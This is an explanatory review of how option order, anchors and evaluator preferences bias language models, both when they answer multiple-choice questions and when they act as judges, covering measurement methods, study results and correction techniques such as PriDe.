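# Order, anchoring and evaluator-preference biases in language models: measurement and mitigation

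## What counts as a bias in a model's answers?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, called the prompt. Its answers depend on everything in the prompt, including details that have no bearing on the question. For example, a model may pick a different winner when the order of two essays is swapped, or its estimate of a price may drift towards an arbitrary number in the prompt. Researchers call such an effect a bias when it consistently shifts answers in one direction. They study it both in models that answer questions and in models that grade texts written by people or other models. Bias here means a systematic error of judgement, like those psychologists were cataloguing in people by the 1970s, rather than prejudice against a social group.

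### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer text (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). A model that answers "B" to a multiple-choice question has put some probability on "B", some on "A", and a little on thousands of other tokens.

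A toy case in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of only three words. The model first gives each word a raw score, or logit: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, "cat" gets 0.66, "ball" 0.24 and "car" 0.10. At 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it drops to about 0.50. Higher temperatures give more varied but less coherent text. Instead of sampling, one can always take the most probable token, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls greedy decoding. In practice, people request this by setting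 the temperature to 0.

Temperature changes how large a bias looks. If a model that compares two essays always puts a probability of 0.55 on whichever essay comes first, it will choose the first essay about 55% of the time at temperature 1 and every time under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can also hide a bias. If an irrelevant change to the prompt lowers the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.70, the greedy answer stays the same, so comparing only the answers won't reveal the shift.

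People outside the company often cannot read a model's token probabilities, which would be the obvious remedy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine providers and found that most of the providers do not disclose them. Outsiders then have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. For some models, they can no longer choose the temperature either. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that changes it from the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

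### Models as graders

A large language model (LLM) judge is a model that scores a text or chooses the best of several texts. People use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive. *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists their main uses as ranking the outputs of models, filling public leaderboards, and helping to train reward models. Developers train a reward model to score answers, then use its scores to train other models. A consistent error in a judge can therefore affect a published ranking or the behavior of a later model.

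In pairwise judging, the judge compares two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores one text at a time, say from 1 to 10. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared, while pointwise scores can miss small differences in quality. Reward models are pointwise judges. *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of tests for judges, describes them as scoring each response separately, with the higher score winning. The order of two responses can't affect a judge that scores them separately, but their length or style still can.

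*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularized the use of LLMs as judges. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with these human judges in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%. Those figures leave out ties and the cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers changed places. When Zheng and colleagues counted such reversals as ties and included all ties, agreement was 66%, against 63% among humans. GPT-4 still did as well as a person, but a judge can agree with people most of the time and still have a bias. The 85% figure doesn't measure order bias because it leaves out the comparisons in which order decided the result.

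### The test

The basic experiment is older than language models. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate uncertain quantities with rules of thumb that usually work but lead to "systematic and predictable errors". In one of their examples, people take blurred objects to be far away, so they overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good.

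Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to demonstrate an effect they called anchoring. The experimenters spun the wheel in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among those who had seen a 65. Tversky and Kahneman reported that paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

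The same design works for language models. A researcher changes one feature of the prompt that should not matter, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answers shift in a consistent direction over many questions.

Keeping everything else fixed is hard. To test for order effects, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge model in both orders. Anthropic's Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. But the first answer was also labelled "Assistant A". When the experimenters changed the names, the share favouring the first answer fell to 11% and the share favouring the second rose from 0% to 29%. Much of the apparent preference for the first answer was therefore a preference for a name. Changing the names had little effect on GPT-4, which gave consistent verdicts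 in 65% of cases before the change and 66% after.

Position bias and token bias are easy to confuse. A model shows position bias when it favours an option because of its place in the list, and token bias when it favours an option because of its label, such as "A", whatever the option says. Selection bias is their combined effect on which option the model chooses.

The shift must also have a direction. Yagubyan rewrote a judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. If such changes favour no particular kind of answer, they show fragility rather than bias, and adding or subtracting a constant can't correct for them. A bias belongs to a particular model under a particular prompt, and its direction can differ between models. The 2023 judges mostly leaned towards the first answer. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey pooled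 results from eight models of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generation and found that they chose "Response B" about 61% of the time.

### Telling bias from noise

A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so a single change of verdict after swapping the order of the answers doesn't establish order bias. Repeating the same prompt several times shows how often the verdict changes without a swap. Drawing on earlier studies, Norman and colleagues put the share of identical verdicts above 95% at temperature 0, but as low as 70% at temperature 1.

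Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. According to Thinking Machines Lab, as reported by Willison (2025), providers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and the batch size can affect the result of the computation.

A measurement of noise can easily include order effects. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Since the order of the answers also varied at random between runs, some of that 13.6% may be position bias. To separate the two, one can run each order several times, measure noise by the variation within each order, and measure bias by comparing the averages of the two orders.

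Averaging over repeated runs removes noise but not bias. For example, a judge might compare 100 pairs of essays. In 60 pairs one essay is clearly better, and the judge picks it in either position. In the other 40 the essays are close, and the judge always picks the one that comes first. Its repeatability is perfect because it gives the same verdicts whenever it is run on the same prompts, so averaging more runs would not change the results. When every pair is also shown in the opposite order, the judge picks the same essay in the 60 clear pairs and the other essay in the 40 close ones. Its position consistency (the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the same text after a swap) is therefore 60%. Over the 200 verdicts, it picks the first essay 140 times, or 70%, whereas a judge indifferent to order would pick it 100 times.

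Real judges can come close to this imaginary one. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half, so the imaginary judge would score 0.20. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.192, the highest of the 21 judges they tested. It was also the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 (1 means perfect agreement with itself), so a test of repeatability alone would have ranked it best.

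### When the detail is evidence

The hard part of applying the test is deciding which details should not matter. A number from a wheel of fortune plainly should not, and the participants in the 1974 study watched the wheel spin. Other details carry information, so it may be sensible for the answer to change with them.

If a teacher thinks an essay deserves 6 out of 10 and learns that an equally careful colleague independently gave it 8, moving to 7 is reasonable. Moving to 8 ignores the teacher's own judgment, and even moving to 7 would be a mistake if the 8 had come from a roll of dice. So an experiment in which a model's grade rises after it sees a high earlier grade does not by itself show a bias. The experimenter has to make the earlier grade worthless as evidence or work out how much weight it deserved. It also matters what the model could tell from the prompt, because an unexplained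 number may look like a hint from someone knowledgeable, and following such a hint is not irrational.

Order is usually the clearest case of bias, because the quality of an essay does not depend on whether it comes first. Search results are an exception, since search engines put what they rate best at the top. Length is harder to classify because a longer answer often does contain more. To test the effect of length alone, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. The judges were 2023 models: Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between extra length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Those tests used a single set of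 instructions and a different measure, so the two results cannot be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

### The families of bias

Order effects, including position bias and token bias, arise whenever a model chooses from a list, such as the options in an exam question or the outputs of two models being compared.

An anchor is a number in the prompt that should not affect the answer but may pull the answer toward it. The usual measure, the anchoring index, divides the shift in the typical answer by the distance between a high and a low anchor; for the wheel of fortune it is 20/55, or about 0.36. Order and anchoring effects can overlap. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending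 order. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so the anchor depended on the order of the numbers.

Evaluator preference has two senses. In the first, a model gives someone else's judgement more or less weight depending on who is said to have made it, such as a doctor or a layman, a person or another AI. This is source bias if the weight goes beyond what the evidence warrants. In the second, the model is itself the evaluator and favours some texts over others. Examples are verbosity bias, which is favouring a longer text when the extra length adds nothing, and self-preference, which is favouring its own output more than its quality warrants.

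Zheng and colleagues named three of these effects in LLM judges in 2023: position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias, a term they borrowed from social psychology. They had clear evidence for the first two but only a suggestive comparison for the third. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. They could not tell whether the bias existed, because they had little data and a proper test would have required rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which they saw no easy way to do. Human votes are also an imperfect standard for comparison because, as Padolsey points out, people who grade texts have biases of their own.

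## Why does reordering multiple-choice options change the answer?

Developers often compare language models using multiple-choice tests, which a program can mark. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) checked whether the scores depend on the position of the correct answers. (This is not the Zheng behind MT-Bench.) They tested 20 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, with four-option questions on 57 subjects; ARC-Challenge, on school science; and CommonsenseQA, with five options per question.

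In one experiment they moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. The percentages of correct answers for four of the models were:

| Model | Original places | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
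| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B, a model from Meta, gained 15 points when every correct answer was at A and lost 12 when every one was at D. Falcon-inst-40B did best when the correct answers were at D and worst when they were at A. Moving the answers also changed how models ranked. Llama-30B trailed GPT-3.5 by 14 points on the original test but led it by 3 when all the correct answers were at A. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, often favoured different letters.

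Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example of reordering changing a model's answer to a single question. They asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. They then rotated the options so that each appeared once at every letter. The model answered A all four times, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three orders, "heat" still had between 32% and 44% of the probability, and the option at A had the rest. The model favoured both "heat" and A, but its preference for A was stronger.

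### Measuring the preference

Counting how often a model chooses each letter can give a misleading measure of its preference for certain letters, because the correct answers may not be evenly spread. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses an exam for Ukrainian judges in which 28.9% of the correct answers are at A and 21.5% at D, so a model that knew every answer would choose A more often than D.

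Zheng and colleagues therefore used recall. The recall of A is the share of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right. They computed it for every letter and took the standard deviation:

$$\text{RStd}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the recall of letter $i$, $\bar r$ is the average recall and $n$ is the number of letters. A model that answers every question correctly has 100% recall for each letter and a deviation of zero, wherever the test places the correct answers. On MMLU, the recall deviation was 8.5 points for llama-30B and 5.5 points for GPT-3.5.

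Recall deviation can still mislead if the questions with answers at D are harder than those with answers at A. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, for example, Hanna and Feng (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately from 0 to 100, so order could not affect the scores, but its accuracy on MMLU questions with the answer at D was only 77.4%. Their sample included 41 questions whose correct answer was something like "all of the above", which a model can't sensibly score alone, and 37 of them had that answer at D. Without those questions, accuracy at D rose to 82.6%. Rotating the options removes the problem because every question then contributes once to the recall of every letter.

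A low deviation also doesn't mean that the answers are stable. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, its recall deviation dropped from 5.6 to 0.8. Yet its flip rate, the share of questions on which its choice changed under rotation, fell only from 55% to 53%. Its answers still changed, but they no longer leaned towards particular letters.

Ok and colleagues worked out how the two properties combine. Over a full set of rotations, a model that sticks to one option chooses each letter exactly once on that question. Only the questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven, which gives an exact formula:

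$$\text{spread of letter shares}=\text{flip rate}\times\text{skew of the changing answers}$$

The spread and the skew are both standard deviations across option letters. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same spread, 0.02, as a model that changes its answer on 10% of questions with a skew of 0.20. The spread alone therefore can't distinguish these models, although the first changes its answer four times as often.

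### Letters or places

In an ordinary test the second option is always labeled B, so a preference for the letter B (token bias) looks the same as a preference for the second position (position bias). Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the prompt in two ways. First, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. If the model prefers a position, shuffling should mostly remove the imbalance between letters. Second, they removed the labels and had the model answer with the text of an option, which should remove any preference for a letter.

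For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the recall deviation was 5.5 with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Across all 20 models, removing the labels lowered the deviation by an average of 6.4 points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias was a main cause of selection bias and that position bias was present but irregular. But removing the labels lowered llama-30B's deviation only from 8.5 to 7.0, and it raised llama-2-70B's from 4.1 to 4.9, possibly because that model's token and position biases had been cancelling each other out.

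Removing the labels also changed how the experimenters scored the open models. With no letters to compare, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each option's text, adjusted for length, and took the highest as its answer. Part of the drop in recall deviation may therefore come from the new scoring method. Average accuracy on MMLU also fell by 2.1 points.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, tested the effects of letters and order separately. To test letters, they left the options in place and labelled them D, C, B, A. To test order, they reversed the list but kept each option with its original letter. On MMLU, Google's Gemini Pro changed its answer on 19% of questions when the letters were reversed and on 32% when the options were reversed. Across six benchmarks and three commercial models (Gemini Pro, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5), order had the larger effect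 in 17 of 18 comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

This result may not contradict the 2023 one, although both studies tested GPT-3.5, because they used different measures. Wei and colleagues counted every change of answer, while recall deviation captures only changes that favour some letters over others. Reordering could change many of a model's answers without favouring any one position, while the model's preference for certain letters could change fewer answers but consistently towards those letters.

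Ovcharov's 2026 results point towards position as the cause. He had models choose from exam answer options without seeing the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option about 9% of the time with Latin letters or digits and 10% with Cyrillic letters, so its tendency to avoid the first option did not depend on the label. Its preference for the last option did vary, from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters. Zheng and colleagues' finding that letters matter most therefore does not hold for all models.

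### Why some answers change and others don't

A model may give the same answer to one question in every order but change its answer to another, and a preference for A does not explain this difference. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, argued that the answer changes when the model is unsure between its top two or three options and their positions affect which one it picks.

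They tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. For each question, they used the correct answer to look for the best and worst order of the options, then reported the difference in accuracy between the two. For GPT-4, this gap was 13 points on logic puzzles, where it normally scored 92%, and 53 points on abstract algebra, where it normally scored 57%. These gaps are wider than those in the answer-moving experiment because the best order can differ from question to question and because the answers vary randomly.

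The gaps tended to be larger where the models made more errors, which fits the idea that uncertainty matters. One exception was InstructGPT's largest gap, 74 points, which was on the logic puzzles, where it had its second-best score. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the affected questions. One of those questions offered both "overpriced" and "expensive" as descriptions of goods in shops. Order had the most influence when the two leading options were first and last, and less when they were adjacent.

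Zheng and colleagues objected that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had never removed or shuffled the option labels, so the reported "positional bias" might be a bias towards particular letters. They also pointed out that the study covered only two models and few tasks. These are fair objections to the claim about position, but they don't affect the claim about uncertainty, which Zheng and colleagues' own data support. When they corrected for the letter preference, the answers that changed were mostly ones in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually its second choice.

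Ok and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, using 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They measured a model's uncertainty on each question by the gap between its two most probable options in the original order, with a smaller gap meaning more uncertainty. When they compared a question whose answer changed under rotation with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The changed answers also tended to move to the letters that the model favoured in general. Letters and positions rotate together in this design, so it can't show which of the two the model prefers, and the correlation with uncertainty doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the changes.

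### Separating the preference from the belief

The simplest way to reduce the effect is permutation averaging, which means asking each question with the options in several orders and averaging the probability that each option receives. This doesn't require knowing whether the letters or the positions cause the effect. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option under every letter once. That still takes four times as many queries as asking each question once.

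Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to a fixed preference for that letter (the prior) times the model's belief in the option that stands there:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(d_i\mid I)=\frac{1}{Z_I}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\,P_{\text{belief}}(o_{I(i)})$$

In this formula $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, $I$ is the order of the options, $o_{I(i)}$ is the option under that letter, and $Z_I$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The next step is to average over the $n$ rotations. The letter stays put while each option passes under it once, so the average is

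$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log P_{\text{obs}}(d_i\mid I)=\log P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)+\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log P_{\text{belief}}(o_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log Z_I\right]$$

Everything in the square brackets is the same for every letter, so any difference between the averages for A and B must come from the prior. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 recovers the prior. Dividing the observed probabilities by the prior and rescaling again gives the belief.

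Suppose a question has two options, "yes" at A and "no" at B, and the model gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. After a swap, with "no" at A, it gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. It chooses A both times, so its answer changes from "yes" to "no". Averaging the logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean, which is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.6}\approx0.648$ for A and $\sqrt{0.3\times0.4}\approx0.346$ for B. Rescaled, the prior is about 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. Dividing the first pair of probabilities by the prior gives 1.07 for "yes" and 0.86 for "no", or 0.56 and 0.44 after rescaling. The second pair gives the same result. The model slightly favours "yes", but its much stronger preference for A hid this.

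To reduce the number of model calls, PriDe rotates the options for only a small share of the questions, such as 5%. It averages the priors from those questions, then asks each remaining question once and divides the model's answer probabilities by the average prior. With four options and a 5% share, this takes 1.15 times as many calls as an ordinary test.

On MMLU, PriDe lowered llama-30B's recall deviation from 8.5 to 3.6, close to the 3.2 with full rotation. But it raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.0%, against 57.2% with full rotation. PriDe also lowered GPT-3.5's deviation from 5.5 to 2.8. For llama-2-70B, which had little bias initially, the deviation rose from 4.1 to 5.7, so the correction can add error.

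### Where the correction falls short

PriDe assumes that the model's preference for a letter doesn't depend on which option has that letter, and that its belief in an option doesn't depend on the order. The shortcut also assumes that the preference is about the same for every question. The two-option example can't test these assumptions because it has two observed numbers and two unknowns, so the formula always fits. With four options, the four rotations give 12 independent probabilities, but the formula has only six unknowns, so it may not fit. If the formula held exactly for each question, dividing out the prior would make the model choose the same option in every order.

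Ok and colleagues found that correcting for a model's letter preference mostly doesn't stop its answers from flipping when the options are reordered. They applied PriDe, a method for making this correction, to their open-weight models on benchmarks with at least four options. It narrowed the gap between the best and worst letters for the correct answer from 16.7 points to 9.6, so the letter preference was real and partly removable. But the flip rate barely changed, because 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. They did not determine whether the remaining flips came from errors in estimating the prior, preferences that vary between questions, or beliefs that depend on the order.

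A method from Wei and colleagues did better on this point. It asks each question in one order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. In Ok and colleagues' tests, it removed about a third of the flips, narrowed the gap to 8.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added stability came from consistent errors. Reversing four options also swaps only A with D and B with C, which cancels a bias that changes steadily from A to D but not a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones. Dividing out the PriDe prior before multiplying removes some of the remaining bias, and it reduced the gap to 5.3 points.

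Both methods need token probabilities, which most providers do not disclose. Zheng and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers to each prompt, which removes much of PriDe's efficiency advantage. Hanna and Feng instead took a majority vote over the rotations, which needs only the chosen letters.

### Near-perfect scores hide the effect

Many recent models answer almost every MMLU question correctly, which makes a bias hard to detect there. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, with each question's options in every possible order. Tamba registered his predictions before half of the data was in. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that range on standard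 MMLU, so he argues that a null result there means the bias was not measurable, rather than that the models are unbiased.

Ok and colleagues set out the arithmetic behind the upper limit. If a model's choice changes between orders, at least one of its choices is wrong. With $K$ options and an average accuracy of $A$, the flip rate therefore cannot exceed $K(1-A)$. A model that scores 98% on four-option questions can change its answer on at most 8% of them, and no two rotations can differ in accuracy by more than 8 points. Order therefore can't change such a model's MMLU score much. But the same model may be unsure far more often on harder material, which its MMLU results would not show.

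The lower limit is less general. Llama-7B scored only 33.7% on MMLU in 2023 and had a recall deviation of 18.5 points, one of the largest that Zheng and colleagues measured.

### Newer models and harder questions

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the answer-moving experiment on MMLU. When models were asked to answer without reasoning or examples, the gap between the best and worst letter was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 12.1 for the largest Qwen3 model tested. The 2023 gaps were 27 points for llama-30B and 13 for GPT-3.5. In the same study, DeepSeek V3.2 was almost unaffected by the answer's position when it reasoned at length before answering. The improvement is uneven across languages. Even when asked to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English.

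Some apparent order sensitivity in recent models is noise. Ok and colleagues gave 535 MMLU questions to three closed OpenAI models, with the options in different orders and twice in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer in 1.6% of cases after reordering and in 1.7% after a plain repeat. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.7% and 6.2%. Reordering had a statistically clear effect of its own only for GPT-6 Luna, at 21.0% and 16.8%.

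*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that shuffling the options on the Law School Admission Test made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of eight reasoning models. Six of them scored above 90%, so a ceiling effect could explain their results, but not those of the two small models, which scored between 53% and 63%. Accuracy after a random shuffle is a weak test of whether a model favours one letter, though. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters before and after the shuffle, a model that favours C gains about as many correct answers as it loses. Moving every correct answer to the same letter would reveal the preference.

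Ovcharov's hidden-question test gets well below the ceiling. Without the questions, models must choose the option that looks most like real law. The correct answers were fairly evenly spread over the 8,128 items, but the choices of some models were not:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
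| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

Ovcharov also moved the correct answer through all four positions on 400 of the items. Sonnet 4.6 found it 12% of the time at A and 65% at D, while GPT-5.6 found it about half the time in every position. A model that ignored the content would be right at each letter exactly as often as it chose that letter, so its four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet's added up to 143% and GPT-5.6's to 201%, so both recognised some correct answers. GPT-5.6's even results are better evidence of a weak position bias than any MMLU score, because accuracy near 50% can rise or fall a lot with position. Sonnet's preference probably does much less harm in a normal exam. It scored 74% on these items when it could read the questions, so it had to guess less often.

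Longer lists of options make the problem worse. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports that models keep a smaller share of their average accuracy in the worst order as the number of options grows. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models scored best on MMLU-Pro in the published order and lost accuracy after even small changes to the answer's position. The paper attributes this to position bias, although models that had memorised the published test would show the same pattern.

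One reason is that models can become less certain as the number of options grows. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Gemma 4 12B gave its top option a probability below 0.9 on 7% of questions with two options and 29% with twenty. Qwen3-8B was unsure at a similar rate but changed its answers more, so models also differ in how strongly order affects them when they are unsure. The paper also tested five models fine-tuned to make decisions. Shuffling the options on MMLU-Pro changed between 31% and 55% of their answers, even though all five gave the same answer whenever a request was repeated.

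## How much does order affect a model comparing candidates?

A model with enough knowledge can answer a multiple-choice question correctly whatever the order of the options, but there is often no correct answer when it picks the better of two essays or the strongest of several job applicants. Researchers therefore measure the effect of order by showing the model the same candidates in different orders and comparing its verdicts, rather than by the loss of accuracy.

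### Three measures

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of order in over 150,000 evaluations by 15 judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, none newer than 2024. The judges compared answers to MT-Bench questions and solutions to software tasks from another benchmark, DevBench. Each MT-Bench answer was compared with the one from Vicuna-13B, an early open model, and each DevBench solution with a human's.

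If a judge must choose between texts X and Y and sees them in both orders, there are four possible results:

| Choice when X comes first | Choice when Y comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First (X) | Second (X) | Consistent, X wins |
| Second (Y) | First (Y) | Consistent, Y wins |
| First (X) | First (Y) | Inconsistent, favours the first place |
| Second (Y) | Second (X) | Inconsistent, favours the second place |

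Position consistency is the share of pairs that fall in the top two rows. Preference fairness describes which way the other pairs lean. If $p$ pairs favour the first place and $r$ favour the second, Shi and colleagues calculate

$$PF_{\text{raw}} = r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p}-p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p}$$

and rescale the result to run from −1, for a judge that always picks the first text, to 1, for one that always picks the second. The formula is simpler than it looks. The right-hand side equals $r-p$, so preference fairness is just $(r-p)/n$ for $n$ pairs. A judge with 80 consistent pairs out of 100, 15 that favour the first place and 5 that favour the second has a consistency of 0.80 and a fairness of −0.10. With 10 inconsistent pairs on each side, its fairness would be a perfect 0 and its consistency still only 0.80.

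The third measure, repetition stability, checks for noise. The experimenters give the judge the same prompt several times, take the share of runs that produce the most common verdict, and average that share over all prompts. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature 1. Most judges scored above 0.85, and the researchers concluded that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation.

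A score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because three runs with two options can split no worse than two to one. A judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75. But the scores can be converted into something more useful. When three runs split two to one, the stability is 2/3, and two of the three possible pairings of runs disagree. The chance that two identical runs disagree is therefore about twice the distance between the stability score and 1. Comparing this with the share of verdicts that change after a swap gives a rough idea of how much of the inconsistency is noise. For some of the judges on MT-Bench:

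| Judge | Winner changes on a plain repeat | Winner changes after a swap | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | under 1% | 24% | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14% | 41% | 0.32 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | 0.18 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini both have a position consistency of 0.76. Swapping the candidates' order causes almost all of GPT-4o's reversals, but random variation between runs could account for most of o1-mini's. This comparison is approximate because the repeated runs covered only a sample of the questions.

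A judge's results on one task did not carry over to another. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell from 0.57 on MT-Bench to 0.23 on DevBench, where its fairness score of 0.75 means it nearly always chose the second solution. GPT-4 showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favored the first on DevBench, with a fairness score of −0.13.

Shi and colleagues also had four judges pick the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 with pairs to 0.68 with three answers, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline is expected, since a judge now has to pick the same answer three times instead of twice to be consistent.

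### Close candidates

Shi and colleagues found that order matters most when the candidates are of similar quality. They estimated the quality gap from the judge's verdicts. A candidate's win rate is its share of consistent wins plus half the share of ties and inconsistent pairs, and the gap is how far that rate is from one half. Position consistency rose with the gap for every judge.

Part of this relationship comes from the win-rate formula. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the other 40% add 20 points to each side's win rate, so no candidate can score below 20% or above 80%. An inconsistent judge therefore can't produce a large gap in win rates, even between an excellent answer and a terrible one. A fair test of the relationship needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same verdicts.

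Shi and colleagues found that at least 12 of their 15 judges gave the same verdict on more than half of the MT-Bench pairs. The pairs that divided the judges were the most prone to position bias. The lengths of the question and of the whole prompt did not help predict either measure of position bias, and the length of the answers slightly improved predictions of only one, fairness.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

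Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, measuring position bias as the difference between the first answer's win rate and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. For most of the judges, they also measured the flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changed when the answers were swapped, on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

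| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

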